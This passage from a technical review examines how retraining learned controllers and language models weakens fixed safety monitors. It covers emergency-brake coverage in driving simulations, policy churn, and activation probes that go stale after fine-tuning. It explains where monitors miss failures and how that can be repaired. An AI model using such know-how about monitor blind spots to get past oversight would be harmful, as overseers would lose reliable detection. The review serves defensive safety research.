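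It is also unclear why C5's failures were harder to catch. C5 may have driven faster, or hit more things from the side, but the published results don't break crashes down by speed, direction or type of obstacle. Comparing traffic levels helps only a little. Doubling the pedestrians barely changed C2's failure rate, while doubling the vehicles raised it from 0.50 to 0.69 per kilometer. With C5, the brake did slightly better in the heavier vehicle traffic, catching 60% of failures compared with 57% in h0, even though the controller failed far more often there. Terrosi and colleagues had noted that conditions that are harder for the controller need not be harder for the monitor. They also hoped to learn which features of the training, the environment or the monitor cause coverage to fall, but their results do little to identify them.

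### How much could be chance

The paper gives no confidence intervals or crash counts, so a reader can only estimate the sampling error. A run ends at its first crash, so each checkpoint can have at most 600 crashes per traffic level. The true number could be close to 600 or well below it, because Terrosi and colleagues write in one place that runs continued until a crash and in another that a run could also end at its destination.

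If all 600 runs ended in a crash, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 points for a measured coverage of 75% and about 4 points for 60%. A fall of 15 points is more than five standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and it would remain unlikely with half as many crashes. The fall also appears at all four traffic levels.

The rise in accidents is less certain. In h2, 600 crashes would mean about 150 accidents for C2 and 240 for C5, over roughly 870 and 1,180 km. With these counts, the 95% interval for the change in accidents per km is from a 4% fall to a 45% rise. Averaged over the four levels, the rise is 13%, with an interval of about 2% to 26%. If only half the runs had ended in a crash, this interval would include zero.

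There are other reasons to treat the rise with caution. Sixteen of each checkpoint's runs share the same route, so they don't count as sixteen independent tests. C2 also produced the best of the five systems, and the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

All 20 accident rates equal the failure rate multiplied by the missed share, to the last published digit, so they don't provide a separate check on the other figures. The design guarantees this relationship, because a replay covers the same distance as the original run. But it seems the team multiplied figures already rounded to two decimals, and in h0 that rounding alone could account for the 4% rise.

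These doubts are about whether the controllers would rank the same way on new trips. On the trips they drove, C5 had more accidents per kilometer than C2, apart from the rounding problem in h0.

More trips with these five checkpoints can't establish whether another round of training would produce the same result. Terrosi and colleagues trained the car only once, and reinforcement learning involves a good deal of randomness, so a second training run could leave the controller with quite different faults.

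Some earlier results suggest that the fall in coverage may vary a lot. At an Italian workshop in February 2021, Terrosi and colleagues presented a version of the experiment in which the brake prevented 75% of crashes for C1, 82% for C2, 75% for C3, 77% for C4 and 74% for C5. Coverage fell by 8 percentage points from C2 to C5, about half as much as in the 2022 paper, and by only 1 point from C1 to C5.

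These were probably not the same five checkpoints, although the slides don't specify. The slides' false-alarm figures imply that C1 crashed about every 17 seconds, if the simulator ran at ten steps per second as in the later study. Even at 50 km/h, that would be more than four crashes per kilometer, compared with about one per kilometer in 2022.

In the workshop talk, the team gave more weight to the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for random guessing. It fell from 0.68 to 0.28, and the team concluded that training had brought the monitor closer to guessing. But the coefficient also depends on false alarms. As crashes become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, and the coefficient falls even if the brake prevents the same share of crashes. This is roughly what happened between C1 and C5, as crashes became rarer and the brake continued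 to prevent a similar share of them.

### Limits of the simulated car

Even with the brake, C5 had an accident every 4.5 to 8 km, depending on traffic. Terrosi and colleagues used such an immature car so they could count many crashes, which would be very rare in a finished product. A mature controller has presumably already lost most of its easy failures. We can't tell from the simulation whether the monitor's coverage of such a controller would fall more slowly with further training, or whether the few remaining failures would be the hardest for the monitor.

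The study also counts every crash equally, so scraping a fence at 10 km/h adds as much to the accident rate as hitting a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h. An 18% rise in accidents could therefore increase total harm by more than 18%, or by less.

The study left out accidents that the monitor causes. It also ended each run once the brake had prevented the crash, so it did not test what the controller would have done next. After an emergency stop behind a parked truck, the same controller might have driven into the truck when the brake released.

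False alarms were common enough to matter in a real car. In the two levels with extra vehicles, they doubled from 0.4% of time steps at C1 to 0.8% at C5. At ten steps per second, 0.8% is one false alarm every 12 or 13 seconds on average. They may have come in bursts, and some were early warnings of real crashes, but a car that braked for all of them could hardly drive in traffic. Engineers would have to make the monitor less sensitive, and it might then catch fewer failures than the table shows.

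The robot-arm experiments by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show how false alarms can determine whether a monitor is worth having. They calculated the losses when a robot abandons its attempt and starts again after each alarm. When the controllers failed in 11% to 14% of attempts, none of the monitors demonstrably reduced losses compared with never intervening. The team then disturbed one robot's movements so that it failed more often, and one type of monitor did reduce losses in three of six tests. All the failures were timeouts, so the losses were in time rather than injuries. The same reasoning applies to cars, because a better controller leaves the monitor fewer crashes to prevent while the false alarms continue. A monitor can therefore become less worthwhile after retraining even if its coverage stays the same.

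Terrosi and colleagues call their results a "proof of existence". They don't expect the numbers to apply to real cars, and conclude only that a safety argument cannot assume such effects are rare or impossible. The fall in coverage supports this conclusion well, and the rise in accidents supports it less firmly, though Popov and Strigini had already shown in theory that such a rise is possible. The simulation adds an example that came from ordinary training rather than from numbers chosen to make the point.

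Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller, though they acknowledge that this is much more work than testing each one separately.

### Follow-up work since 2022

Terrosi and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with better-trained controllers, several training runs and a monitor that can cause accidents. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The University of Florence's record of the original paper lists six citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

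The result has also had little visible influence on general advice about monitors. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend surrounding learned components with simpler guards, and argue that such designs can provide strong assurance "with only weak assumptions on the behavior of AI and ML components". They don't cite the driving study, which bears directly on this claim. If a guard stops only some accidents, expecting its coverage to stay constant requires a strong assumption about the learned component. They do recommend several layers of guards rather than a single brake, which would help if the layers have different weak spots.

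A fixed monitor can also become outdated because the vehicle changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tests a "shield", a form of runtime assurance that calculates braking distance from the vehicle's mass and braking force. The simulated vehicle had collisions when it became heavier or its brakes became weaker and the shield kept the old values. Updating the values eliminated the collisions. The cause in this case was a wrong assumption about the vehicle, which engineers can correct by measuring the vehicle, without having to observe any failures.

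The closest follow-up, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), studies robots instead of cars. A robot learns to place a cube in a tray while a fixed AI model judges from images whether it has succeeded. Failure is obvious when the robot is still holding the cube high above the tray, but much harder to see when the cube hovers just above the bottom of the tray. Training can remove many of the high hovers and leave the low ones, so the judge has fewer failures to detect, but a larger share of them are hard to see.

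The main experiment trained the controller on the simulator's own record of success rather than on the monitor's outputs, so training did not reward it for evading the monitor. Its failures still became harder to detect. The paper calls this effect "coverage shift" and recommends reporting how often missed failures occur overall, as well as the share of failures the monitor misses.

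## Experiments on how reinforcement-learning updates change a controller

Terrosi and colleagues' totals don't show whether their fifth checkpoint failed in places where the second had driven safely. There is good reason to expect some such failures, because the controller uses the same weights in every situation, so a training update can change its chosen actions even in states that the update did not use. This change is called policy churn.

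Most of the evidence on churn comes from experiments on video games and simulated robots that had no safety monitor. These experiments measured how actions and rewards change but did not directly measure coverage. Other researchers have trained controllers with a monitor switched on, and their results allow some rough estimates of coverage.

### How an update reaches other situations

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive an approximate formula for churn. It applies to controllers that learn alongside a second network, the value network, which estimates how much total reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. DDPG, the algorithm in the driving study, works this way. Suppose an update uses only the state s, and u is some other state. The action at u then changes by roughly

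Δa(u) ≈ α × k(u, s) × g(s), where k(u, s) = ∇π(u) · ∇π(s)

The step size, α, sets how far each update moves the weights.

The action gradient, g(s), is how fast the estimated reward at s rises as the action increases. If the action is the car's speed and the value network rates faster merging as better, g(s) is positive. Because g(s) depends only on s, the state in the training data, the formula includes no check on whether the change makes sense at u.

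The kernel, k(u, s), measures how much the actions in states u and s depend on the same weights. The gradient ∇π(s) lists, for each weight, how much the action at s would change if that weight increased slightly. The kernel is calculated by multiplying ∇π(u) and ∇π(s) entry by entry and adding up the results. When an update changes the action at s, the action at u moves in the same direction if the kernel is large and positive, does not change if it is zero, and moves in the opposite direction if it is negative.

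The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small updates. When the training batch contains many states, the change in u is the average of their effects.

A toy controller has one weight for each of three features: an open lane ahead, a vehicle alongside and a parked van. It sets the car's speed by adding up the weights of the features that are present. A highway merge has the first two features, (1, 1, 0), and a street lined with parked vans has the first and third, (1, 0, 1). For this controller, ∇π is the list of features, so the kernel between the two states is 1 and the kernel of the merge with itself is 2. A gradient update on the merge that raises the speed there by 4 km/h therefore raises the speed past the parked vans by 2 km/h.

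Five such updates would raise the car's speed on the street with the vans from 25 to 35 km/h, even though the controller had trained only on highway merges. If a pedestrian then stepped out 8 meters ahead and the controller failed to brake, the emergency brake from the earlier example could no longer stop the car in time.

In a real network, the kernel changes as the weights change. A developer could calculate the kernel for any two states, but would have to know which pairs to check.

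### The chain effect

The value network churns too. Its estimate at u changes by its own kernel times the temporal-difference error at s, which is the gap between its old estimate and a target built from the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. Tang and Berseth describe how the two kinds of churn feed each other:

1. An update on highway merges shifts the value network's estimates for streets with parked vans.
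2. When the controller next trains on such a street, its action gradient comes from the shifted estimates and may push the speed in the wrong direction.
3. The controller's new actions alter the value network's targets, because each target depends on what the controller would do next.
4. The value network learns from the altered targets, and that update spreads to further states.

They call this the chain effect and argue that the errors can accumulate and amplify each other. The derivation shows where the bias enters each update, but not how large it grows over a long training run, which they leave to future work.

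Churn isn't always harmful. In tests of two algorithms on simulated robots, Tang and Berseth found that churn shifted actions, on average, toward higher estimated value. But the value network that produced those estimates was also churning, so they warn that the apparent improvement could be "delusional".

### How many actions change per update

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured churn in two algorithms that learn to play Atari games, DoubleDQN and R2D2. Both estimate the value of every available joystick action and choose the highest, which researchers call the greedy action. For each state, the measure of policy change is

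W = ½ × Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

where π and π′ give the probability of each action a before and after the update. For a greedy policy, W is 1 if the chosen action changed and 0 if it didn't. The average over many states is then the fraction of states in which the controller changed its choice. The team compared the network's weights before and after a single update, using states from the controller's stored experience.

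Across 15 games, one update changed the greedy action (the one the controller rates highest) in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Each DoubleDQN update used 32 recorded steps of play. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of the greedy actions, and the median answer was 1,000.

The churn also continued after the controllers stopped improving. Late in training, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions, even in Pong, where the controller was arguably already playing perfectly.

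A developer can't use the churn per update to work out how much two checkpoints differ, because these percentages don't simply add up. If each update changed a fresh random 9% of states, 20 updates would affect about 85% of them. Tang and Berseth compared DoubleDQN controllers in simplified Atari games with versions of themselves from up to 20 updates earlier, and the greedy action differed in somewhat more than 20% of states. The games and networks were different from those behind the 9% figure, but the gap suggests that many changes soon reverse or repeatedly affect the same states.

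Schaul and colleagues then tested several possible causes:

- Some joystick actions do the same thing, so swapping them is harmless. But churn was similar in games with many and few redundant actions, and most swaps were between actions with different effects.
- A changing controller collects changing data. Churn stayed high when the team trained on data from a fixed policy.
- The value network learns partly from its own shifting estimates. Replacing these with the rewards the controller actually went on to collect made little difference.
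- The best and second-best actions often have nearly equal estimated values, so a tiny error can swap them. An algorithm that widens this gap reduced churn substantially.
- Switching from a deep network to a linear function reduced churn dramatically.

They conclude that the most likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which each update can change the output for every state. The toy controller above churns even though it is linear, so churn doesn't require depth, but these experiments suggest that depth makes it much worse.

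Schaul and colleagues point out that many different policies can earn the same reward, which helps explain how a controller can keep changing its actions and still play well. For example, moving the joystick while a character is falling may do nothing, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up.

For a car with an emergency brake, two policies with the same reward can have different coverage. If the car trains without the monitor and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is fixed, a collision at 25 km/h reduces the reward as much as one at 35 km/h. A flat reward curve is therefore poor evidence that coverage has stayed the same.

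The 2022 measurements are also old and come from networks with 1.7 and 5.5 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. Both papers found that larger networks churn more, but Tang and Berseth saw churn fade in one algorithm as its step size decreased during training. The 9% figure therefore may not apply to a modern driving model.

### Reducing churn during training

Tang and Berseth also propose a remedy called CHAIN. At each update, the algorithm draws a second batch of states besides the usual training batch. It adds a penalty that grows with how much the network's outputs on this second batch have changed since the previous update. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the change that the current update is about to make, but the new weights don't exist yet, so CHAIN uses the most recent change instead.

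CHAIN reduced churn in all four algorithms for which the paper measured it. The paper shows the size of the reduction only in charts, but gives numbers for reward. The clearest gains came with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the controller. PPO applies this limit only to the states in the training batch, so churn in other states can exceed it undetected. The table shows the average reward over six training runs, with networks four times wider than usual.

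| Simulated robot | PPO | PPO with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,795 | 4,668 |

Training more slowly did not work as well. Cutting the step size to a tenth reduced the Ant's reward from 3,069 to 1,024 with TD3, a successor to DDPG, but halving the step size helped DoubleDQN in both games tested.

These gains don't show that the chain effect was the main problem. CHAIN also raised average scores in five of six maze tasks with an algorithm in which the full cycle can't arise, because its value networks learn without reference to the controller. Holding outputs steady therefore seems to help for other reasons as well.

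Removing churn also has a drawback, because a controller that keeps changing its choices tries more actions. Schaul and colleagues had some controllers play with an older copy of their weights, and updated that copy only occasionally. This sometimes reduced performance, and in most games performance collapsed if the team also removed the usual random actions.

A developer worried about coverage could adapt CHAIN by filling the second batch with situations where the monitor is weak, such as cyclists coming from the side. Tang and Berseth didn't test anything like this, and I expect two difficulties in practice.

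The penalty compares the network with its state one update earlier, not with the last released checkpoint, so small changes could still add up over thousands of updates. The penalty would also tend to preserve mistakes the controller already makes in those situations.

### Training with the monitor switched on

Some developers keep a monitor active during training so that trial and error doesn't wreck the machine, but the controller might then learn to rely on it. To test whether this happens, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers, with ten random seeds for each of 88 setups, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*.

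The controllers had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 meters from its target and had to come within 20 meters at less than 0.2 meters per second. The monitor enforced a speed limit that dropped as the craft got closer.

The team's four monitor designs differ in how they check safety and how they intervene. An explicit monitor checks the craft's state against a safe set that engineers defined in advance, while an implicit one uses simulation to check whether a backup controller could still keep the craft safe. When the monitor intervenes, a "simplex" design hands control to the backup, and an "active set-invariance filter" makes the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe. The team used only the implicit simplex monitor on the pendulum.

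The team tested every finished controller with and without its monitor and found that controllers "sometimes" came to depend on their monitors. The table shows the results for PPO with the implicit simplex monitor. In half the setups, the controller lost some reward whenever the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
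| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The dependence arises partly because, without a penalty, each training record pairs the action the controller proposed with the reward that followed the monitor's replacement action. A controller that rushes toward the dock can therefore learn that rushing works, because the monitor always slows it down.

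The team also tried recording the monitor's action instead, but this often worked poorly with PPO. One group of controllers kept the pendulum upright for the full 200 steps with the monitor but for only 65 steps on average without it. This dependence on the monitor varied between random seeds and was less common with a penalty or with soft actor-critic, the other algorithm in the study. In 2D docking, PPO controllers trained with the explicit simplex monitor succeeded about equally often with and without it.

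Coverage can be estimated from the 2D docking results in the table, though Hamilton and colleagues didn't calculate it. This estimate counts every unsuccessful attempt as a controller failure and assumes that the monitor never spoiled an attempt that would have succeeded. Controllers trained without a penalty failed in 66% of attempts on their own and 8% with the monitor, so the monitor prevented 88% of their failures. Controllers trained with a penalty failed in only 54% of attempts on their own, but the monitor prevented just half of those failures, so 27% of attempts still failed. The penalty therefore made the combined system fail more often, even though it improved the controllers themselves.

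This resembles the driving result, but the evidence is weaker. The experiment compares two training methods rather than two checkpoints of one controller, and a few unlucky seeds out of ten could account for much of the difference. In 3D docking, the penalty improved both the controllers and the systems. An unsuccessful attempt may also have been a harmless timeout. Still, the estimate illustrates that high coverage can be a bad sign, because a reckless controller produces many failures that the monitor can easily catch.

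### Learning beside an unreliable recovery controller

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, studied a monitor that switches to a recovery controller instead of only braking. They trained three simulated walking robots: the HalfCheetah, which moves in a plane; the four-legged Ant; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. Whenever the robot's height or tilt left a safe region, the recovery controller took over and tried to bring the robot upright. This controller was trained beforehand and stayed frozen, like the fixed monitor on a car. The safe region began small and grew during training, so recovery often started well before a fall was certain.

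The paper's training method, SafeExplorer, changes how the main controller learns from these episodes. It doesn't credit the main controller with the recovery controller's actions. It also trains the main controller to imitate recovery actions, but only from successful recoveries.

| Robot | Falls during training, PPO without recovery | Falls during training, SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 |
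| Ant | 37,600 | 866 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 |

The reductions are smaller if we also count the falls from training the recovery controller. If we add all of those falls to the total for a single training run, the reductions are about 21-fold for the HalfCheetah, 2-fold for the Ant and 3-fold for the Go1.

The choice of which action to record during recoveries made a large difference. One comparison method used the same recovery controller but recorded the main controller's proposed action, much like the no-penalty setup in the docking study. On the Ant, this method led to about 52,000 falls, more than PPO had with no recovery.

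Daneshmand and colleagues also tested whether the learned controllers depended on the recovery controller by switching it off near the end of training. The HalfCheetah and the Ant earned about as much reward as before. The Go1's reward fell by 11%, from 5,384 to 4,800, so the Go1 still relied on it to some extent.

One of their measurements is close to a measure of coverage. They logged every state in which a robot left the safe region during a training run, then replayed the recovery controller from each of those states. They did this for SafeExplorer and for an otherwise identical variant that didn't imitate successful recoveries.

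| Robot | Exits, with imitation | Recovered | Exits, without imitation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80,546 | 99.8% | 338,671 | 100.0% |
| Ant | 16,366 | 91.3% | 35,150 | 70.4% |
| Go1 | 94,212 | 97.0% | 255,881 | 97.4% |

On the Ant, the same frozen recovery controller recovered from 91% of exits with one main controller and 70% with the other. The difference came from where and how the robot lost its balance under each main controller. On the other two robots, recovery worked nearly every time, so changing the main controller had little effect on the success rate, as Popov and Strigini's covariance formula would predict.

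These are not true coverage figures, because many robots that left the safe region would have stayed upright without help. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The number of exits is large enough to rule out chance within that run, but another run with the same method might give a different result.

### Whether alarms teach only what the monitor already catches

Training on a monitor's alarms may mainly remove failures the monitor already covers, because it raises no alarm for the ones it misses. For the two-situation car before retraining, about 99% of successful emergency stops involve an obstacle ahead, but the crashes are split almost evenly between obstacles ahead and obstacles from the side. A developer who trained only on the stops would collect one example from the side for every 90 from ahead.

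Shared weights complicate this argument because training on obstacles ahead also changes how the controller responds to obstacles from the side, and could make those responses better or worse. So the composition of the training data isn't enough to predict which failures will disappear.

The docking study offers some support for the worry that retraining can weaken a fixed safety monitor. In 2D docking, the explicit simplex monitor intervened on an average of 242 steps per attempt when PPO controllers trained without a penalty for interventions, and on about one step when they trained with it. But the share of attempts that failed despite the monitor fell only from 15% to 12%, which could easily be chance.

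The monitor's rule may not have covered some of those remaining failures. At 20 meters from the target, its speed limit works out to 0.24 meters per second, but Hamilton and colleagues count any arrival above 0.2 as a crash. A spacecraft arriving at 0.22 would crash without breaking the limit. However, the published results don't separate crashes from timeouts. Not every intervention prevented a failure, either, since the controllers trained without a penalty still docked successfully in 83% of attempts with the monitor off.

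The Ant results suggest the opposite. SafeExplorer imitates only successful recoveries, so its extra examples all come from cases the recovery controller could handle. If these examples taught the robot only about such cases, successful recoveries should have become rarer while failed ones stayed about as common. Calculating from the figures in the table, there were roughly 40% fewer successful recoveries with imitation than without it, but 86% fewer failed ones, down from about 10,400 to 1,400.

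Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that imitation steered the Ant toward states in which its weak recovery controller worked. The kind of signal may matter, because a penalty indicates that an action was wrong, whereas a recovery action gives the controller something to do instead. The same movement may also help from a worse position. A controller could learn only braking from an emergency brake, which would be of limited use against a cyclist coming from the side.

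Developers can also retrain on failures that raised no alarm. Hamilton and colleagues describe adversarial retraining, a family of methods that search for situations in which the controller behaves unsafely and generate training data from them. The search can include the monitor's blind spots if the developer looks for controller failures rather than alarms. A related design, the neural simplex architecture, estimates what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened and adds that estimate to the training data. The controller then learns more from each failure the monitor caught, but still nothing from those it missed. The team planned to test this design but didn't include it in the study.

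A direct test would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on the monitor's alarms and the other on an equal number of examples from all the controller's failures, including those the monitor missed. The replay method from the driving study could then measure coverage for both copies. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

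## Experiments with other frozen checkers, from activation probes to people

The emergency brake in the driving simulation has its own laser, so retraining can lower its coverage only by changing which failures occur and how they unfold. Many other checkers depend on signals from the component they check. Retraining can weaken these checkers even if the failures stay the same, because the signals that used to precede a failure may change. For example, a monitor might predict crashes from jerky steering. If retraining makes the steering smoother but the car still crashes in the same places, the monitor will miss crashes it used to predict.

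Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors that work separately from a learned model by whether they analyze the model's input, its internal representation or its output. Retraining doesn't affect what a camera shows in a given situation, so for a monitor that analyzes only inputs, it can change the failures to be detected but not the signals used to detect them. For monitors that use internal representations or outputs, it may change both. Researchers have studied the two problems almost entirely separately, using language models to study changed signals and a game with human players to study changed failures.

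### Probes on a language model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect something, such as a harmful request. A linear probe calculates a score

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights that the probe learned from labeled examples. A high score triggers an alarm. Probes are popular because they cost much less to run than a second model acting as a guard.

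Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested what happens when developers update the model and leave the probe alone. The experiment used two openly available models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four monitoring tasks:

- harmfulness: harmful prompts versus harmless ones
- privacy: prompts that contain personal information versus similar ones that don't
- refusal: unsafe prompts versus safe ones that merely sound unsafe
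- high stakes: artificial prompts about high-stakes situations versus low-stakes ones

Duan trained probes at six layers of each model, with five probes per layer and task, then froze them and applied up to 12 updates to each model. Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The others were fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. Three quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells, to test.

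The results are in AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive prompt above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Duan counted a loss of 0.05 or more as a large drop and considered a probe unusable below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
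| Quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning with QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. "Merged" means that Duan then folded the added weights into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model. Quantization is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning is meant to change them. This may explain why quantization changes the activations so little.

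The 2,520 cells provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. Merging made almost no difference to which probes failed, so the two LoRA rows are nearly the same experiment, leaving four distinct fine-tunings of each model. The gap between 2% and 45% is far too large for this to matter, but smaller differences are less certain. For example, Duan used QLoRA only with safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data, so QLoRA's worst result may partly reflect the data.

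The prompts and their labels were the same before and after each update, so the whole loss came from changed signals. Duan measured whether the probes recognized these fixed prompts, not whether they caught the model's own failures. The results aren't coverage figures, because a harmful prompt does no damage if the model refuses to answer.

AUC can understate how much worse a probe would perform in practice. The harmfulness probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A deployed probe also has a fixed alarm threshold, so if an update lowered every score by the same amount, the probe would miss more of what it should catch even though its AUC stayed the same.

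### Which probes went stale

Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for privacy, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates include cells with quantization, which did little damage. With fine-tuning alone, the privacy rate was above 80%.

One reason may be that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information from text, which probably changed the activations that the privacy probes used. But this can't be the whole explanation, because privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates in a later set of tests.

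Duan also concluded that retraining a behavior doesn't always make its probe stale, because the refusal probes held up fairly well after safety fine-tuning. A follow-up by Bakker and Louizos (2026), *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, casts doubt on this. They trained probes on the same collection of prompts and fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse unsafe requests. Ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one, which Duan had also used. Refusal probes therefore may not be safe to leave unchanged after safety fine-tuning.

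The difference between quantization and fine-tuning held up better. In the follow-up, quantization lowered the scores of probes on the larger model by at most 0.003, though it lowered them by 0.02 to 0.04 on the smaller model.

A stale probe may give little sign that anything is wrong. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the internal representations that a toxicity classifier relied on. The classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to chance level, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its wrong answers had confidence above 80%.

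The paper acknowledges that the noise was not a real model update. The noise was also larger than the paper's description of 2% suggests, because the formula for random noise adds that much to each of about 900 coordinates, which comes to roughly 60% of the representation's total length. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how often real updates break a classifier, but it shows that average confidence is a poor warning sign.

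### Repairing a probe without new labels

If an update changes a prompt's activations from h to h′, the frozen probe's score changes by w · (h′ − h), even if the change is unrelated to the prompt's meaning. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The updated activations therefore still contained the information, but the old weights were no longer aligned with it.

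This suggested a cheaper repair that needs no labeled examples:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model and save both sets of activations.
2. Find a map, A, that turns the new activations into something as close as possible to the old ones.
3. Apply A to the new model's activations before they reach the frozen probe, so that the score becomes w · (A h′) + b.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan deliberately mismatched the old and new activations, the procedure made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from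 the same prompts.

Realignment works because the prompts still mean what they meant before. It would not help an emergency brake whose controller has started hitting cyclists from the side. The brake's laser readings are still accurate, but they don't include those cyclists, so remapping the readings can't reveal them. Developers who use realignment also need to keep the old model, or at least its saved activations.

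Bakker and Louizos tried to design less fragile probes. Their probes describe each prompt by how far its activations are from those of a fixed set of reference prompts, using several layers at once. After refusal fine-tuning, these probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 on the smaller model and about 0.01 or less on the larger one. Running the reference prompts through the updated model, which would cancel out a shift that affected every prompt equally, was no better overall and sometimes worse.

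### Predicting which probes to check first

Duan also tried to predict which probes would go stale before testing them on the updated model. These predictions used the monitoring task, the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and some properties of the original activations. Duan compared the predictions with simple averages from similar cells and scored both by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right.

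For a family of updates missing from the training data, the predictions scored 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best averages. For a model missing from the training data, the predictions scored 0.67 and the best averages 0.64, so the extra information helped very little. Because the study included only two models, the predictions for each one relied on data from the other.

Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, not which ones to skip. This advice suits a developer with hundreds of probes and little time, but it is harder to apply to a car with one emergency brake.

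### Failure predictors for learned controllers

All of these updates quantized or fine-tuned language models, and none trained a controller with reinforcement learning. The nearest equivalent for controllers is a failure predictor, a monitor trained on a controller's past behavior to detect when the controller is about to fail.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built a predictor of safety violations for controllers that rate every available action by the total reward they expect from it. The predictor divides the ratings into bands and groups two states together if each action's rating falls in the same band in both. A collection of decision trees then estimates the probability of a violation from the groups the controller has visited during an attempt.

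The team tested the predictor on 1,000 new attempts at each of three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart has to balance a pole without rolling too far from the center. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock its way up a hill without leaving the track on the other side. In Highway Driving, a car has to drive fast on a three-lane road without hitting other vehicles.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms |
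|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 46 |

Most alarms came early enough to allow a response, but the team let every attempt run to its end. The figures therefore show how many violations the predictor detected in advance but don't measure how many a monitor could have prevented.

Each predictor was tested only on the controller it had learned from, so the results don't show how well it would work after that controller was retrained. Retraining could disrupt the predictor by shifting the controller's ratings, which are grouped into bands 0.2 wide in Highway Driving. Suppose retraining raised the ratings of all five actions by 0.3 in every state. The controller would drive exactly as before, because the order of its ratings would be the same. But every rating would move up one or two bands, so the predictor would mistake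 familiar states for different ones or fail to recognize them, and it ignores states it doesn't recognize.

Real retraining wouldn't shift every rating equally, but the experiments on policy churn showed that a value network's estimates change even in states the latest update did not use. Zolfagharian and colleagues come close to addressing this issue when they discuss having too few unsafe attempts to learn from. They suggest collecting more from the later stages of the controller's training, because those attempts more closely resemble the final controller's behavior.

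A failure predictor that uses only a robot's movements might survive retraining better than one that uses the controller's internal activations. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts robot arm failures from how much the robot has just revised its planned movements and how large those movements are. The team compared how well ActProbe and SAFE-MLP, which uses internal activations, predicted failure from the first quarter of an attempt. On tasks from the predictors' training, the two did about equally well on average. On new tasks, ActProbe's AUC was 0.71 to 0.76, while SAFE-MLP's was 0.59 to 0.71.

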